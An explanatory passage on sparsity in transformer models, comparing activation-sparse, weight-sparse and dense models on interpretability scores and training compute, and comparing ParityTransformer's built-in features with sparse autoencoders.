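Sparsity constraints can be applied without dividing the data into classes. They limit how many units may be active at once, or how many weights may differ from zero. Unlike layer-wide entropy, activation sparsity depends on the layer's axes, because rotating a layer with a few active units generally makes nearly all of its units active. Activation sparsity also doesn't require a layer to discard what varies within a class. In a small model trained on children's stories (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina,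 2026, *Sparse Transformer*), only 8 of the 8,192 units in a layer may be active for each token, but the choice of those eight can still encode up to about 89 bits.

Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe a unit from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict which of 20 new texts would activate the unit. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for units in a sparse model, 66.7% for a dense model with equally wide layers, and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The sparse model needed layers eight times as wide as the dense model with the same loss.

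The extra compute needed at larger scale is clearest in the ParityTransformer of Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), described in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. With 1.3 billion parameters, it needed 20 billion tokens of training text to reach the loss that a dense model reached with 3 billion, and each token took 1.2 to 1.6 times as long, depending on the version. They estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute, though the upper figure corresponds to a slowdown of 2.1 times per token, which they measured only in a smaller model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the weights sparse instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they found that the parts of such a network responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same loss, but Mack and colleagues put the compute needed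 for training at 100 to 1,000 times that of a dense model.

Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained afterwards to rewrite a dense model's activations as a few active features. The ParityTransformer's built-in features gave better control in editing experiments but scored lower on automatic descriptions, at 0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891 for two kinds of autoencoder. Another advantage of the ParityTransformer is that its sparse code is the only input to the steps that process each token separately, so a person who reads the code has seen everything those steps act on. Attention has no such code in this model, because a bottleneck there gave less interpretable features in early trials.
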